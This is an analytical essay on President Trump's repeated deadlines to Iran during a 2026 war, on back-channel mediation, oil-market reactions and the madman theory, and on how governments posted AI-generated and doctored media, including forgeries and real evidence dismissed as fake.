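
President Trump set Iran five deadlines in one month in the spring of 2026, mostly on Truth Social, and carried out none of the threats attached to them. But he had bombed Iran twice in the previous nine months, both times during negotiations.

The war began on February 28, 2026, with a joint American and Israeli attack. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and Gulf states, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the channel between Iran and Oman that had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. Reopening the strait soon became Trump's main public demand.

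### Five deadlines in a month

On March 21 Trump gave Iran 48 hours to open the strait fully, or the United States would "obliterate" its power plants. *Trump has delayed several deadlines for Iran* (Bedayn, 2026) describes what followed. Twelve hours before the deadline, he announced that talks were going well and postponed the strikes for five days. On March 26 he warned Iran to get serious "before it is too late," then later that day extended the deadline to April 6. On March 30 he added oil wells and possibly desalination plants to the targets, in a post where he also called a deal probable.

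On April 4 he posted that 48 hours remained before "all Hell" would descend. The next day, Easter Sunday, he moved the deadline to 8 p.m. on Tuesday, April 7, and on Monday he suggested that the new deadline was final.

At 8:06 a.m. on Tuesday, April 7, Trump wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight." He added that he didn't want that to happen but that it probably would. At 6:32 p.m. he announced a two-week ceasefire, according to the Washington Examiner's *Thirty-nine days* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that he extended the truce indefinitely when it expired on April 21, even though he had just threatened to resume the bombing.

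The table sets these threats beside the earlier and later ones.

| Date | Threat | Deadline | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Attack if Iran refused a nuclear deal | 60 days | Israel attacked on day 61 |
| June 19, 2025 | Might join Israel's attack | Decision within two weeks | US bombed nuclear sites two days later |
| February 2026 | Largest US buildup in the region since 2003 | Nuclear talks under way | US and Israel attacked on February 28 |
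| March 21 | Destroy power plants | 48 hours | Postponed by five days |
| March 26 | "No turning back" | End of the five days | Extended to April 6 |
| April 4 | "All Hell" | 48 hours | Moved to April 7 |
| April 5 and 7 | Destroy power plants and bridges | 8 p.m. on April 7 | Ceasefire |
| April 21 | Resume bombing | That day | Truce extended, blockade kept |
| June 21 | "Hit Iran very hard" over its allies in Lebanon | Immediately | US strikes in July, after attacks on ships |
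| July 22 | Destroy one bridge or power plant for each ship attacked | Each attack | No sign of it by mid-August |
| August | Bomb Oman if it interfered in Hormuz | None | No reported attack |
| November 22 | Major strikes if talks fail | After New Year | Still open |

An Iranian official could draw two conflicting lessons from this record. Trump carried out none of the five dated threats he made in the spring of 2026. Yet the June 2025 and February 2026 attacks both came during negotiations, on days when no deadline expired. Anyone who had relied on the two weeks Trump mentioned in June 2025 would have been wrong by about twelve days.

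The target of a threat was a better guide than its deadline to whether Trump would carry it out. In 2025 and in February 2026, the bombs hit nuclear sites, military targets and leaders. Most of the threats he abandoned were against power plants and bridges, which the UN secretary-general warned would be illegal to attack. This pattern is easy to see afterward in a dozen cases, but Iran would have been rash to risk its power grid on it.

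### From the truce to December

The truce did not settle who controlled the strait. American and Iranian delegations met in Islamabad on April 11 and 12 but failed to agree, and on April 13 the US Navy began blockading Iran's ports. On June 17 the two presidents signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to negotiate a final settlement. Four days later Trump threatened Iran and demanded that it rein in its allies in Lebanon (Raw Story, *Trump threatens to reignite Iran war with fiery new ultimatum*, 2026).

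In July Iran attacked ships in the strait. Trump declared the ceasefire "over," and American strikes followed within days. Axios' *Trump revels in fire and might while selling the Iran war's end* reports that he posted videos of the explosions while demanding an end to the war. The blockade, lifted after the June memorandum, resumed on July 14.

Iran also made threats. On August 17 a senior official told Reuters that Iranian policy was turning from defensive to "fully offensive," Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *Iran Threatens to Go On Offensive in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). In September Iran said it would declare a prohibited zone starting at the American blockade line, the Associated Press reported in *Iran says it plans to announce a new 'exclusion zone'* (2026). By then Trump had turned from deadlines toward economic pressure. Hilotin, in *Trump shuts the door on Iran deal*, dates Trump's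 refusal to return to the June arrangement to late August.

As of early December, neither side has given way. On December 4 Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, wrote on X that the strait would stay closed until the United States met all seven of Iran's conditions. These include sanctions relief, compensation for war damage and an end to all threats against Iran, according to Israel National News' *Iran challenges Trump over Hormuz, refuses to back down on seven demands* (2026). Trump says he no longer needs a deal. Also on December 4, he told a defense forum that the United States could attack "very quickly, very soon" or wait a little while, according to ANI's *We can finish them off whenever we want* (2026).

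The United States and Iran also dispute whether the strait is closed. The US military says it has guided more than 4,000 commercial ships through in recent months and that its blockade has turned back 163 others, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claims almost daily that a tanker has hit a mine, and independent monitors have struggled to check those claims. The US military says the shipping lane is free of mines, but also that it destroyed two mine-laying drones between November 29 and December 3. A shipowner reading both governments' statements has much the same problem as a foreign ministry reading Trump's posts, and the drones are probably the best evidence either has.

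### What mediators carried while Trump posted

During the March and April deadlines, the United States and Iran were bargaining through Pakistan, Egypt and Turkey. Axios' *Trump threatens Iran with "hell" if Hormuz strait isn't open* reported on April 4 that Vice President JD Vance and the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, led the indirect talks. Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, carried messages between them.

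These messages were much more specific than the posts. On March 25 Pakistan delivered a 15-point American proposal that covered Iran's nuclear program, its missiles, the strait and sanctions. Iran rejected it and sent back five points, including war reparations and recognition of its sovereignty over the strait. On April 4 Iran was still refusing any temporary truce and wanted a permanent end to the war, with guarantees against another attack. The next day Pakistan proposed a 45-day truce in two phases, and Iran answered with ten points. That week Trump posted about bridges, hell and a wonderful outcome, sometimes in the same post.

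The posts visibly interfered with the talks by setting off public disputes over what Iran had asked for and whether the two sides were talking. On March 23 Trump said that Iran had called him and wanted a deal. Iran's foreign ministry replied that it was only reviewing proposals from mediators. On April 1 he said Iran had asked for a ceasefire, and the ministry called this "false and baseless." In August the two sides contradicted each other over whether they were talking, according to The Irish Times' *Status of US-Iran talks uncertain as ship struck in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). They did so again in September, when Trump said Tehran wanted an agreement "quickly and badly," according to The National's *Iran dismisses US talks as Strait of Hormuz crisis deepens* (2026).

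After Trump posted that Iran was desperate, Iranian officials could hardly admit to negotiating without seeming to confirm his claim. Kurizaki's theory predicts this harm from publicity, which doesn't depend on whether anyone believes the post.

Trump also threatened a mediator. In late July Oman and Qatar were trying to broker a compromise over shipping routes (Eichner and Ben Ari, 2026, *US and Iran seek Hormuz compromise as Trump keeps military option open*). By mid-August Oman was close to its own agreement with Iran, and Trump threatened to bomb it if it got in the way. The National's *Iran and Oman near Strait of Hormuz deal* (2026) reported that he also claimed to have a back channel to Revolutionary Guard officers. According to ANI, the United Arab Emirates had been offering since August to arrange talks with the Guard, and Washington had declined.

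The private channels have stayed open throughout. In late September Trump rejected an Iranian offer on Hormuz but kept the negotiating channel open (Edwards, 2026, *Why Trump rejected Iran’s Hormuz deal but kept the negotiating channel open*). Qatar and Pakistan are still mediating in December, and on December 3 Vance met Qatari and Emirati officials to make sure that both countries took the same message to Tehran. The meeting suggests that the White House did not trust its posts to convey its position.

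### Did Iran learn to wait?

Many commentators think Iran learned from the lapsed deadlines that it could wait out the next one. In support, Gulf News cites Trump's July threat to destroy a bridge or power plant for every ship that Iran attacked. The Emirates then reported attacks on their national oil company's vessels and linked them to Iran, but there was no sign that the United States had retaliated as promised.

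Iran's defiance is hard to attribute to the lapsed deadlines because it began before any had lapsed. Iran did not open the strait under the first 48-hour deadline, when Trump had not yet dropped a threat in this war. It also attacked ships in early July, before he made the bridge-for-a-ship threat. If the lapsed deadlines had changed Iran's behavior, it should have been more compliant in March than in July.

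Iran had other reasons to expect Trump to hold back. On April 6, the day before the final deadline, he told reporters he would like to take Iran's oil, but "unfortunately, the American people would like to see us come home." The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s crisis communications skills tested by Iran war* (2026) put average approval of his handling of Iran at about 39.5 percent. Voters wanted a retreat, much as Americans in 1994 had not wanted Clinton to invade Haiti, so audience costs could hardly constrain him. An Iranian analyst could have used the polls to predict the April retreat, without counting deadlines.

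Trump had done more than most presidents to make empty threats damaging to his own credibility. He attacked Barack Obama for failing to enforce a red line in Syria, and in 2018 he announced that the United States "no longer makes empty threats." If these statements constrained him at all, the effect was too weak to show in the table.

Iran may also have had no choice but to wait. According to one report in April, it had lost track of some of the mines it had laid and could not fully reopen the strait. If that is true, even a credible threat could not have made it do so within 48 hours.

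The evidence is consistent with Iran discounting Trump's deadlines, but it doesn't show that the deadlines caused the discounting. An Iranian official could have learned from Trump's past conduct to ignore his deadlines and distrust the talks, and Iran did both. The head of its diplomatic mission in Cairo said on April 7 that Iran no longer trusted the administration because it had bombed the country twice during earlier rounds of talks. In December President Masoud Pezeshkian counted three such attacks and said that Iran was still ready for dialogue.

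### Whether recklessness won the truce

Trump's defenders see the events of April differently. Bay (2026), in *Trump's Art of the Ultimatum*, argues that the threats of economic destruction gave the United States maximum leverage, and notes that the truce came about an hour and a half before the deadline. *Two Ways to Look at the Iran Ceasefire*, from Wake Up To Politics, presents this view alongside the less flattering one known on Wall Street as TACO, short for "Trump always chickens out."

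The favorable account draws on the *madman theory*, the idea that a leader who seems irrational can make threats that nobody would believe from a sensible one. Schelling and Daniel Ellsberg developed it early in the Cold War, and President Nixon adopted it. Destroying a country's entire power supply would be appalling and probably self-defeating, so a calm leader who threatened it would seem to be bluffing. A rival who doubts that the leader is calm has to take the threat more seriously.

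McManus (2019), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, ran the first large statistical test of the theory, using news reports to code which leaders had a reputation for madness. She found that such a reputation hurt general deterrence, the ability to keep other countries from starting trouble. In a follow-up paper, quoted in a review on a Tufts University site, she concluded that a slight reputation for madness "may be helpful" in crisis bargaining. According to the review, leaders who seem extreme about only one issue have had some success with the approach.

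The abstract of a business-school talk, also titled *Crazy Like a Fox?*, suggests why a little madness could work better than a lot. A reputation for madness makes threats more credible but makes it harder to promise peace credibly, and a rival has no reason to give way to someone who may attack regardless.

In the fishing dispute, suppose Arden would lose 30 by giving up the bank and 80 if Belmar attacked. Arden compares its expected loss from holding out with its expected loss from giving way, which includes the chance that Belmar attacks anyway.

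| Belmar's leader seems | Chance of attack if Arden holds out | If Arden gives way | Arden's expected loss from holding out | From giving way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 30% | 5% | 24 | 34 |
| Slightly reckless | 60% | 15% | 48 | 42 |
| Very reckless | 85% | 60% | 68 | 78 |

Arden gives way only to the slightly reckless leader. The very reckless leader's threat is the most believable of the three, but it fails because yielding would make Arden only slightly safer.

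Iran's demands in 2026 look like those of a country in the bottom row. Its negotiators kept asking for guarantees against another attack, and an end to threats is one of the seven conditions Rezaei listed in December. After the attacks of June 2025 and February 2026, Trump hardly needed to seem mad to convince Iran that he might bomb it, but he lacked a believable promise to stop.

The best evidence that the April threats worked is that Iran was refusing any temporary truce on April 4 and accepted one on April 7. But Washington also changed its position. It had demanded that the strait open fully without conditions, and it ended up calling Iran's ten points a workable basis for talks. In early April, while Trump was threatening to flatten Iran, American officials were reportedly pressing Pakistan to arrange a truce. Iran had also endured more than five weeks of bombing, which gave it a reason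 to want a pause regardless of Trump's posts.

The threats also gained little, since by April 9 ships again could not pass through the strait. Cato Institute's *Trump's Madman Diplomacy Isn't Working on Iran* adds that the strait had been open before the war. In his newsletter post *The Beclowning of the Madman Theory*, the political scientist Drezner denies that the truce was an example of the madman theory and says it looked more like a set of coordinated posts. Stephen N R, in *Trump's Iran playbook*, argues that extreme threats produced a short-term truce but left Iran with its leverage. That seems about right, though a deadline may have hurried the negotiators simply by giving them a date to finish by, whether or not anyone in Tehran believed that a civilization would die.

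Frequent threats also weaken the madman strategy, which depends on a leader seeming unpredictable. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026), Nixon used the approach selectively and in secret, while Trump uses it openly and regularly. A leader who makes a wild threat and stops short every week becomes predictable, and by April the term TACO ("Trump Always Chickens Out") described Trump's habit of backing down.

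### Posts against oil prices and barrels

Perhaps none of these posts mattered much next to the bombing and the blocked strait. Oil shipments through Hormuz fell to 12 percent of their February level in March and recovered only to 42 percent in June, according to *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026). Brent crude, the main international oil price, passed $100 a barrel on March 12. *Agentic AI Orchestration of Heterogeneous Economic Models* (2026) reports that it reached about $126 on April 30, three weeks after the truce. The price should not have peaked after the April posts if they had settled the crisis.

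Oil prices also give a rough measure of how believable each post was, because traders bet money on it within minutes. When Trump postponed the strikes on March 23, Brent fell by as much as 15 percent almost at once, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026). Nine days later he claimed that Iran wanted a ceasefire, and the market barely reacted. That night he vowed to bomb harder, and the price rose more than 11 percent, according to a CNN report published by KION. Traders seem to have stopped believing his good news before they stopped believing his threats, as one would expect from the research on reputations for madness. Their doubts about the good news were justified, because the bombing went on.

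Axios' *Oil markets are tuning out Trump's "truths"* (2026) tracked 269 posts by Trump between February 28 and August 19 that mentioned Iran or the strait. The oil price moved by an average of 0.73 percent in the five minutes after a post, against 0.2 percent in an ordinary five minutes, and the effect shrank over time. Ben Cahill, an oil analyst, said that many of Trump's statements had "zero correlation" with the number of barrels leaving the strait.

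The shrinking effect is decent evidence that readers with money at stake adjusted within months, but the measurement isn't clean. When Trump posted while the market was closed, Axios used the first five minutes after it reopened, which are usually turbulent anyway. The posts also tended to arrive with other news. And prices generally calm down as a war becomes familiar, so the change may have less to do with Trump's credibility than it seems.

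Another estimate looks weaker because it depends on a single day. *Trump's ability to talk down oil prices is being tested*, by the French bank Societe Generale, examined 27 of Trump's statements up to mid-June and found that oil fell by 0.31 percent on average the next day. The bank concluded that his messaging had worked. But the largest fall was 13.2 percent, and oil rose by about 0.2 percent on average the day after the other 26 statements.

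Trump posted about Iran or the strait between one and two times a day on average, and some of those posts were probably meant for traders and motorists. Ghalibaf said so in a March post that ArcaMax quotes, writing that "fakenews" was manipulating the oil market. Trump had no reason to stop if Tehran stopped listening, as in the earlier example of a flood of threats. The posts may have backfired, because each attempt to talk down the oil price also reminded Tehran how much the price hurt.

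Still, both sides learned of some of Trump's decisions from his account, where they were mixed in with commentary. The March 23 post announced an order to the military, and the April 7 post announced a truce, so traders and Iranian officials had good reason to react to them. What each side could demand depended on the strikes and the closed strait.

### The limits of one war

The war supports a few limited conclusions. A leader can abandon five deadlines in a month and still attack later, so a rival can't safely treat such threats as empty. Governments can bargain in detail through intermediaries even while making many public threats. And the war started with an attack during talks, not with a misread post.

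This war can't show the effect of message volume by itself. Trump posted constantly, contradicted himself, moved his deadlines and bombed the country he was negotiating with. Any of these could explain why Iran distrusted him, and a leader who posted just as often but kept every deadline might have fared much better. There was also no matching crisis in which a president made the same threats privately.

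Signaling during a war is also a special case. Before a war, the receiver has to judge whether the sender will fight. By March 21 Iran knew that the United States would, and it had to guess how much further Trump would go, a question most of the models and experiments don't cover. The opening strikes had also killed many of the Iranians who had drawn lessons from June 2025, and their successors may have interpreted the same record differently.

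Trump needed only a phone to post his threats, so they are evidence about the effects of easy publishing. They provide little evidence about generative AI, apart from the AI-made pictures and doctored clips that circulated with them.

Records of Iran's Supreme National Security Council would be better evidence. If they ever become public, they could show whether officials held back concessions because they expected another extension, as declassified White House papers showed how Washington read Khrushchev. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump threatens new Iran strikes in 2027 if nuclear talks fail* reported that Trump had threatened major strikes after the New Year, and that two American carrier groups were in the Arabian Sea and refueling aircraft were in Israel. Iran has heard such threats many times, but the deployments are harder to dismiss because the last attack also followed a buildup.

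## Governments that post generated and doctored media

Iran can track an American carrier group itself, but it has to guess what a picture of an attack means. On August 30, 2026, Trump posted a clip of enormous explosions with the caption "Kharg Island being blown to smithereens!!!" Kharg handled 90 percent of Iran's oil exports before the war. *Trump posts AI video of Iran's Kharg in 'smithereens'* (Stewart and Lawder, 2026) could not establish whether he was threatening the island or announcing an attack. Detection software rated the clip probably AI-made, and several hours later there was no evidence that anyone had hit Kharg.

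Official accounts in several countries have posted older kinds of doctored footage as well as *generated media*, meaning images, video, audio or text made wholly or largely by AI. How much this interferes with crisis signaling depends largely on whether viewers are meant to believe the posts.

### Posts that nobody is supposed to believe

In the first week of the Iran war, the White House posted videos that mixed real footage of strikes with clips from films, cartoons and video games. *White House posts so-called 'hype' videos combining real Iran war footage* (Stoddart, 2026) describes one from March 6 that cuts from a scene in *Grand Theft Auto* to a real strike on what looks like a truck, with the game's word for a kill, "wasted," across the picture. The article does not mention AI, and editors could have made the video with the tools of twenty years ago.

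The caption on that video listed the aims of the war: to destroy Iran's missiles and navy and keep it from getting a nuclear weapon. A foreign ministry would want to know those aims, but they appeared beneath a joke. The intended audience was American. Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that the US messaging was much like a continuation of a domestic political campaign. No foreign government is known to have changed course because of the videos.

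Explosive Media, a small Tehran studio, used AI to make Iran's best-known animations. It had been posting Farsi videos with human presenters since June 2025, but few people watched them. On March 7, 2026, it switched to English and to animations that show Trump and others as Lego figures. *Explosive Media*, a report by RRM Canada, a Canadian government unit that tracks foreign information operations, estimates that at least 83 million users saw the animations that month.

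The studio's link to the state is close but indirect. It called itself independent until a representative admitted to the BBC that the Iranian government was a "customer." RRM Canada identified one of its presenters as a member of the social media team that worked for Saeed Jalili in the 2024 presidential election. Jalili represents the supreme leader on the Supreme National Security Council. Because the council could still disown any of the cartoons, they don't commit Iran to anything.

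An embassy that reposts a cartoon can't disown it so easily. *'Slopaganda'*, by EBU Spotlight, a fact-checking project of Europe's public broadcasters, checked the embassy accounts on X against the foreign ministry's own list and found them genuine. The accounts reposted the Lego videos, among other material. In April the embassy in Tajikistan posted an AI video of Jesus striking Trump and sending him flying into hell, which got 23.4 million views in just over two days. The embassy in South Africa shared "Blockade", a song by a German comedian, who replied with another AI sketch in which Trump objects to its publication.

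These posts were official and popular, and they contained next to nothing about what Iran would fight over.

Pro-Iran messaging drew a response from the US government, though not a military one. Aaj TV's *Iran war damaging US reputation and partnerships globally* reports that American diplomats in Bahrain, Azerbaijan and Indonesia warned Washington that the messaging was feeding hostility, and complained that they could mostly share only messages that headquarters had already approved. The clearance system that had slowed traditional diplomatic notes now put them at a disadvantage on social media. FDD's *Rubio Instructs State Department To Actively Combat Adversarial Information Warfare* (2026) describes a leaked cable in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio told embassies to take "an assertive stance" against foreign propaganda and, according to ThePrint, to work with the military's psychological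 operations unit.

The cables show that diplomats were worried, which is weaker evidence than a measured change in opinion. Embassy staff who want more freedom to post have a reason to describe the other side as winning. McNeil (2026), in *AI-savvy pro-Iran groups troll America with Lego Movie-style propaganda videos*, found that the videos had millions of views but that it was unclear how much influence they had.

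Israel used AI differently, to deliver its leader's own message in another language. Early in the war, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu released a video in which an artificial voice made him appear to speak Farsi as he urged Iranians to overthrow their government. Few ordinary Iranians can have seen it, because their government had cut most of them off from the internet. Iran's leaders could see it, and his demand mattered more to them than the dubbing. A government has less reason to expect concessions to satisfy an enemy who calls for its overthrow. But Israel had just helped kill the supreme leader, so his successors can have learned little from the video that they didn't already suspect.

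### False scenes presented as real

The Kharg video falls somewhere between a cartoon and a forgery. PBS's *Vance says Trump likes to 'switch it up' by posting AI video* calls it a "stylized imaginary attack." But the caption was in the present tense, and that same day American forces had bombed Iran for the first time since late July, hitting two launchers on Larak, an island about 660 kilometers east of Kharg. Common Dreams, a left-wing American news site, raised the possibility that Trump had confused the two islands, which would make the post a mistaken boast rather than a threat.

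Iran therefore had to respond within hours to a real attack and to one that had not happened. It answered the attack on Larak with strikes on bases in Jordan and the United Arab Emirates that US forces were using. The head of its state oil company called the Kharg post "laughable." Tehran could have telephoned the island and learned that nothing was burning. Everyone else had to wait for confirmation, because the White House and the Pentagon did not immediately answer Reuters outside business hours.

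The next day, Vice President Vance said Trump would readily admit that he doesn't use his posts to announce military operations, but was "sending a message to the Iranians" (Shakil and Nichols, 2026, *Trump was sending message to Iran with Kharg Island post, says Vance*). But Trump had used the same account to announce submarine movements in 2025 and the postponement of strikes in March 2026. A threat is also only useful if the target knows how to avoid it, and Trump didn't say in the Kharg post what Iran had to do to keep the island.

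A leader can also back away from a picture more easily than from a sentence. In April Trump had posted an AI image of himself as Jesus healing a patient. When even some of his supporters objected, he said he had thought it showed him as a doctor, and the post later came down. In the experiments with the fictional President Smith, voters punished him for dropping an explicit threat but not for dropping a vague one, and a generated explosion with a one-line caption is a very vague threat.

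*Why oil markets are ignoring Trump's "truths"* (Davis and Geman, 2026) reports that Truth Social charges Wall Street firms up to $1.2 million a year to receive posts a split second before others. Software that trades within that split second can't first check whether an event described in a post, such as a fire on an island, really happened.

The Iranian fakes from the war's first days were more clearly meant to deceive. Accounts associated with the Iranian government shared a video of a burning high-rise in Bahrain, according to The Journal's *State actors are behind much of the visual misinformation* (2026). Iranian missiles had hit buildings in Bahrain, but this video was AI-generated. Two cars in it appear stuck together, and a man's elbow passes through a backpack.

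In the other case, the Revolutionary Guards claimed on February 28 that they had completely destroyed an American radar in Qatar that could track ballistic missiles from 5,000 kilometers away. The Tehran Times, a state-aligned English-language newspaper, repeated the claim. Three days later, neither American nor Qatari officials had confirmed it, according to Lead Stories' *Fake Image Of Destroyed Early Warning AN/FPS-132 Radar In Qatar* (2026). The newspaper also posted on X satellite pictures of the site before and after the strike, and the post got more than 950,000 views, according to DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026).

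An Iranian newspaper published before-and-after pictures of a US naval base in Bahrain under the wrong country's name. The "before" picture was a Google Earth image from February 2025, and the "after" picture was an AI-altered copy with the same vehicles parked in the same places. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reports that Google's detection tool found the company's invisible watermark in the altered copy. Genuine satellite images then showed that Iran had damaged the base, including a white dome visible in the "before" picture, so the newspaper had used a fake image to illustrate a real success.

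The US government can't have been the intended audience, since it knew what had happened to its own bases. The pictures were more useful for impressing people in the Gulf and Iran's supporters abroad, and Hegseth, the US defense secretary, thought they were also for Iranians. Tuquero (2026), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, quotes him saying that Iran made up images "to lie to their own people." He was talking about fake footage of a burning American aircraft carrier, which Trump had also mentioned. The clearest harm to Iran was that its fakes gave Washington an easy reason to dismiss claims of damage, some of which were true.

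### How many fakes, and whose

Thompson and Cardia (2026), in *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*, found more than 110 distinct AI-made images and videos in about two weeks, counting each once however many people copied it. The real number must be higher, because they could count only the fakes they found and recognized. The count includes fakes from anyone, so it doesn't measure what governments posted.

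Many of these posts came from people who wanted money. X pays users according to how often others see their posts, which Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* describes as a direct incentive to produce sensational content. Researchers also found accounts in India and Pakistan spreading false claims about the war, apparently for profit. Accounts that repeat Tehran's line with AI pictures are harder to trace to a motive or an employer. Mahsa Alimardani of Witness, a human rights group that works on video evidence, told Tuquero that the people behind them could be sincere sympathizers or contractors.

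The covert networks that researchers could tie to Iran were small. Clemson's team identified about 60 accounts linked to the Revolutionary Guards, some posing as Latina women in Texas or people in the British Isles. Meta removed 294 Instagram accounts, eight Facebook accounts and two pages, and said it had seen no new campaigns connected with the war.

The larger figures count views, which are easy to misread. RRM Canada's report gives 83 million as both a number of users and a number of views, though someone who watched five videos is one user and five views. It puts the likely total at 200 million because platforms deleted many of the videos, but that is an extrapolation. It also estimates that only about 4 million views came from accounts located in Russia or Iran, and concludes that state media helped spread the first video but mattered little afterward. People can disguise their location,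 but it is plausible that state media played a small role and that the cartoons spread because people liked them.

Iran could post in bulk long before it had generative AI, but that didn't guarantee its messages an audience. A 2021 study that Alimardani co-wrote examined more than 9.3 million tweets from Iranian influence operations and found that over 86 percent of those in Arabic got no reaction.

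### Statements forged in an opponent's name

In March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers put a fake video of President Zelensky on a Ukrainian television channel's website. In it he told Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. The Ukrainian government had warned two weeks earlier that such a fake was coming, and Zelensky quickly recorded a denial. No Ukrainian unit is known to have surrendered because of it.

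A similar fake aimed at Russians worked slightly better. In June 2023, hacked broadcasters in Russia's border regions aired a fake address in which Putin declared martial law and a general mobilization. Ukrainian-backed fighters had been raiding one of those regions, which made the announcement somewhat plausible, and some listeners believed it until the authorities denied it.

A more worrying case came from the state-controlled Russian channel NTV. After Islamic State gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow in March 2024, NTV aired a video in which a Ukrainian security official, Oleksiy Danilov, appeared to gloat about the attack. The video combined footage from two old interviews with a synthetic voice. A forged confession like this could give a government a pretext to retaliate or make it harder to hold back. But Putin was already hinting at a Ukrainian connection,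 so the video more likely supported the Kremlin's existing position than shaped it.

In 2026, Operation Overload, a Russia-aligned network that imitates news outlets and intelligence agencies, spread a fake warning attributed to Israeli intelligence. The warning told Israelis in Germany and the United States to be careful in public or stay indoors. The Journal's report gives no sign that Israel or any other government acted on it.

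Many forgeries circulated in India and Pakistan during the four days of fighting in May 2025. One doctored video showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets, and some Indian news outlets ran it as true. Pakistan's military knew how many jets it had lost, and India's could compare the video with its own radar and pilots' reports. Viewers in both countries had no such way to check it, and they were pressing their leaders to hit back.

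Forgeries like these create a problem of authentication, which in every case the supposed speaker could solve by denying the statement through a channel people already trusted. The damage to credibility is harder to see. Arden's voters have learned to doubt videos of Belmar's president, which may help him later if he wants to disown a real one.

### Real evidence dismissed as fake

On February 28, 2026, American strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian authorities said about 170 people died, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that opposition accounts outside Iran called the photograph AI-generated, and that later checks confirmed it was genuine.

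Iran had made the accusation easier on the day of the strike, when its embassy in Austria posted a picture of a child's bloodstained backpack, supposedly from the school, that really was AI-made. Alimardani called this a devastating irony, since the state had illustrated real deaths with an invented picture and so given material to people who denied the bombing.

Private accounts disputed the photograph's authenticity, but this seems to have had little effect on what governments knew. By March 9 a preliminary American assessment had found that the United States was probably responsible. Its investigators presumably had flight records and targeting data, and could reach that conclusion whether or not the graves in the picture were real. Because of the dispute, the families had to prove that their children were dead.

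Alimardani and Rigot also describe how doubt put people in danger when Israel attacked Iran in June 2025. Israel told residents of parts of Tehran to evacuate, sometimes in the middle of the night and during an internet blackout, while AI-made emergency alerts and forged official messages were circulating. People had to decide whether each warning was a manipulation or a sign that bombs were coming. Some Iranians also assumed that their own government was inventing the death toll, until they saw the damage.

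This is the ignored warning that theorists worry about, except that civilians ignored it rather than a foreign ministry. AI was probably not the main cause. Alimardani and Rigot mainly blame decades of lying by the Iranian state, then Israel's own record, and say the forgeries added to existing distrust. Their article is advocacy based on individual cases, and it doesn't estimate how many people ignored a genuine warning because they thought it was fake.

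Early in that war, people were already wrongly calling real pictures fake. EDMO's *The First AI War* describes a photograph of a body in rubble that some users claimed came from Syria, though it was from Tehran. A false caption like this could discredit a real photograph without any mention of AI. Alimardani and Rigot report that users said a displaced young man in Gaza was AI-generated because the lettering on his blanket was garbled. It was a cheap blanket decorated with misspelled English.

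Politicians can exploit this doubt. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the tactic in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), using five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real scandals involving politicians, and some then read the politician's dismissal of the story as misinformation. The dismissal raised support for the politician when participants had read about the scandal, but it was largely ineffective when they had seen a video.

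The result for video is less reassuring now than when the researchers ran the experiments, before anyone with a phone could make a convincing clip. If voters come to treat video as they treated text, a leader caught on camera making a threat could later deny having made it, which would weaken audience costs. In the earlier bluffing example with free messages, a penalty of 200 for backing down held the risk of war to 10 percent. If voters believed such denials half the time, the expected penalty would fall to 100 and the risk would rise to 15 percent. The experiments concerned scandals at home, though, and a threat a president has repeated for weeks in front of reporters is much harder to deny than one remark on a tape.

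### Could a fake start a war?

Dumbacher's *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025), an essay in Foreign Affairs, warns that a convincing fake could persuade a nuclear-armed leader that a first strike had begun. It also warns that AI-assisted intelligence software could falsely indicate an enemy mobilization. Her argument starts from a night in 1983 when a Soviet early warning system reported an American missile attack and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. She wants humans to stay in control of early warning in every nuclear state, including the United States.

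The usual reply is that governments don't rely on social media for such things, because they have satellites, radar and intercepted communications and can telephone one another. None of the fakes in this war seems to have fooled a government about a military event. Commercial firms can help too. When pictures online showed the airport terminal in Niamey, the capital of Niger, on fire during a militant attack, the satellite company Vantor's own images showed that the pictures were false (Chopra, 2026, *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*).

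How easily a state can disprove a fake depends on what the fake shows. A state can check at once whether its own oil terminal is burning, and it can usually check within hours whether a rival's army is moving. Satellites can't show whether a rival's president privately gave an order, so a forged recording of one would be the hardest of these to disprove. Even a check that takes hours may be too slow, since a missile can travel between India and Pakistan in minutes.

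Messages in private channels can be forged too. In 2008 a hoax caller using only his own voice led Pakistan's military to prepare for war. In the summer of 2025 someone used an AI imitation of Rubio's voice to contact three foreign ministers through the messaging app Signal. Nothing came of it, but foreign ministers are among the officials expected to tell real messages from false ones. Officials can also be credulous about good news. In May 2025 Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told his Senate that a British newspaper had called Pakistan's air force the undisputed king of the skies, but the newspaper page was fake.

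Petrov's case in 1983 shows both that an official warning system can raise a false alarm and that the person in charge can have the sense to doubt it. A false report that arrives through a channel the military trusts is more dangerous than a clip on a president's phone, so Dumbacher's fear about intelligence software is the stronger half of her argument. If analysts' software summarizes social media in bulk, a hundred copies of one fake can look like a hundred separate reports.

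Third parties have fewer ways to check claims than the states in the dispute do. During the Iran war, commercial satellite companies limited public access to their sharpest images to prevent their use in targeting, and DW found that fabricated images helped fill the gap. Shipowners, journalists and small Gulf states without satellites lost much of what they could have used to test either side's claims. The United States has also closed the FBI and State Department offices that tracked foreign influence campaigns, which probably weakens its ability to answer forgeries more than its ability to detect attacks.

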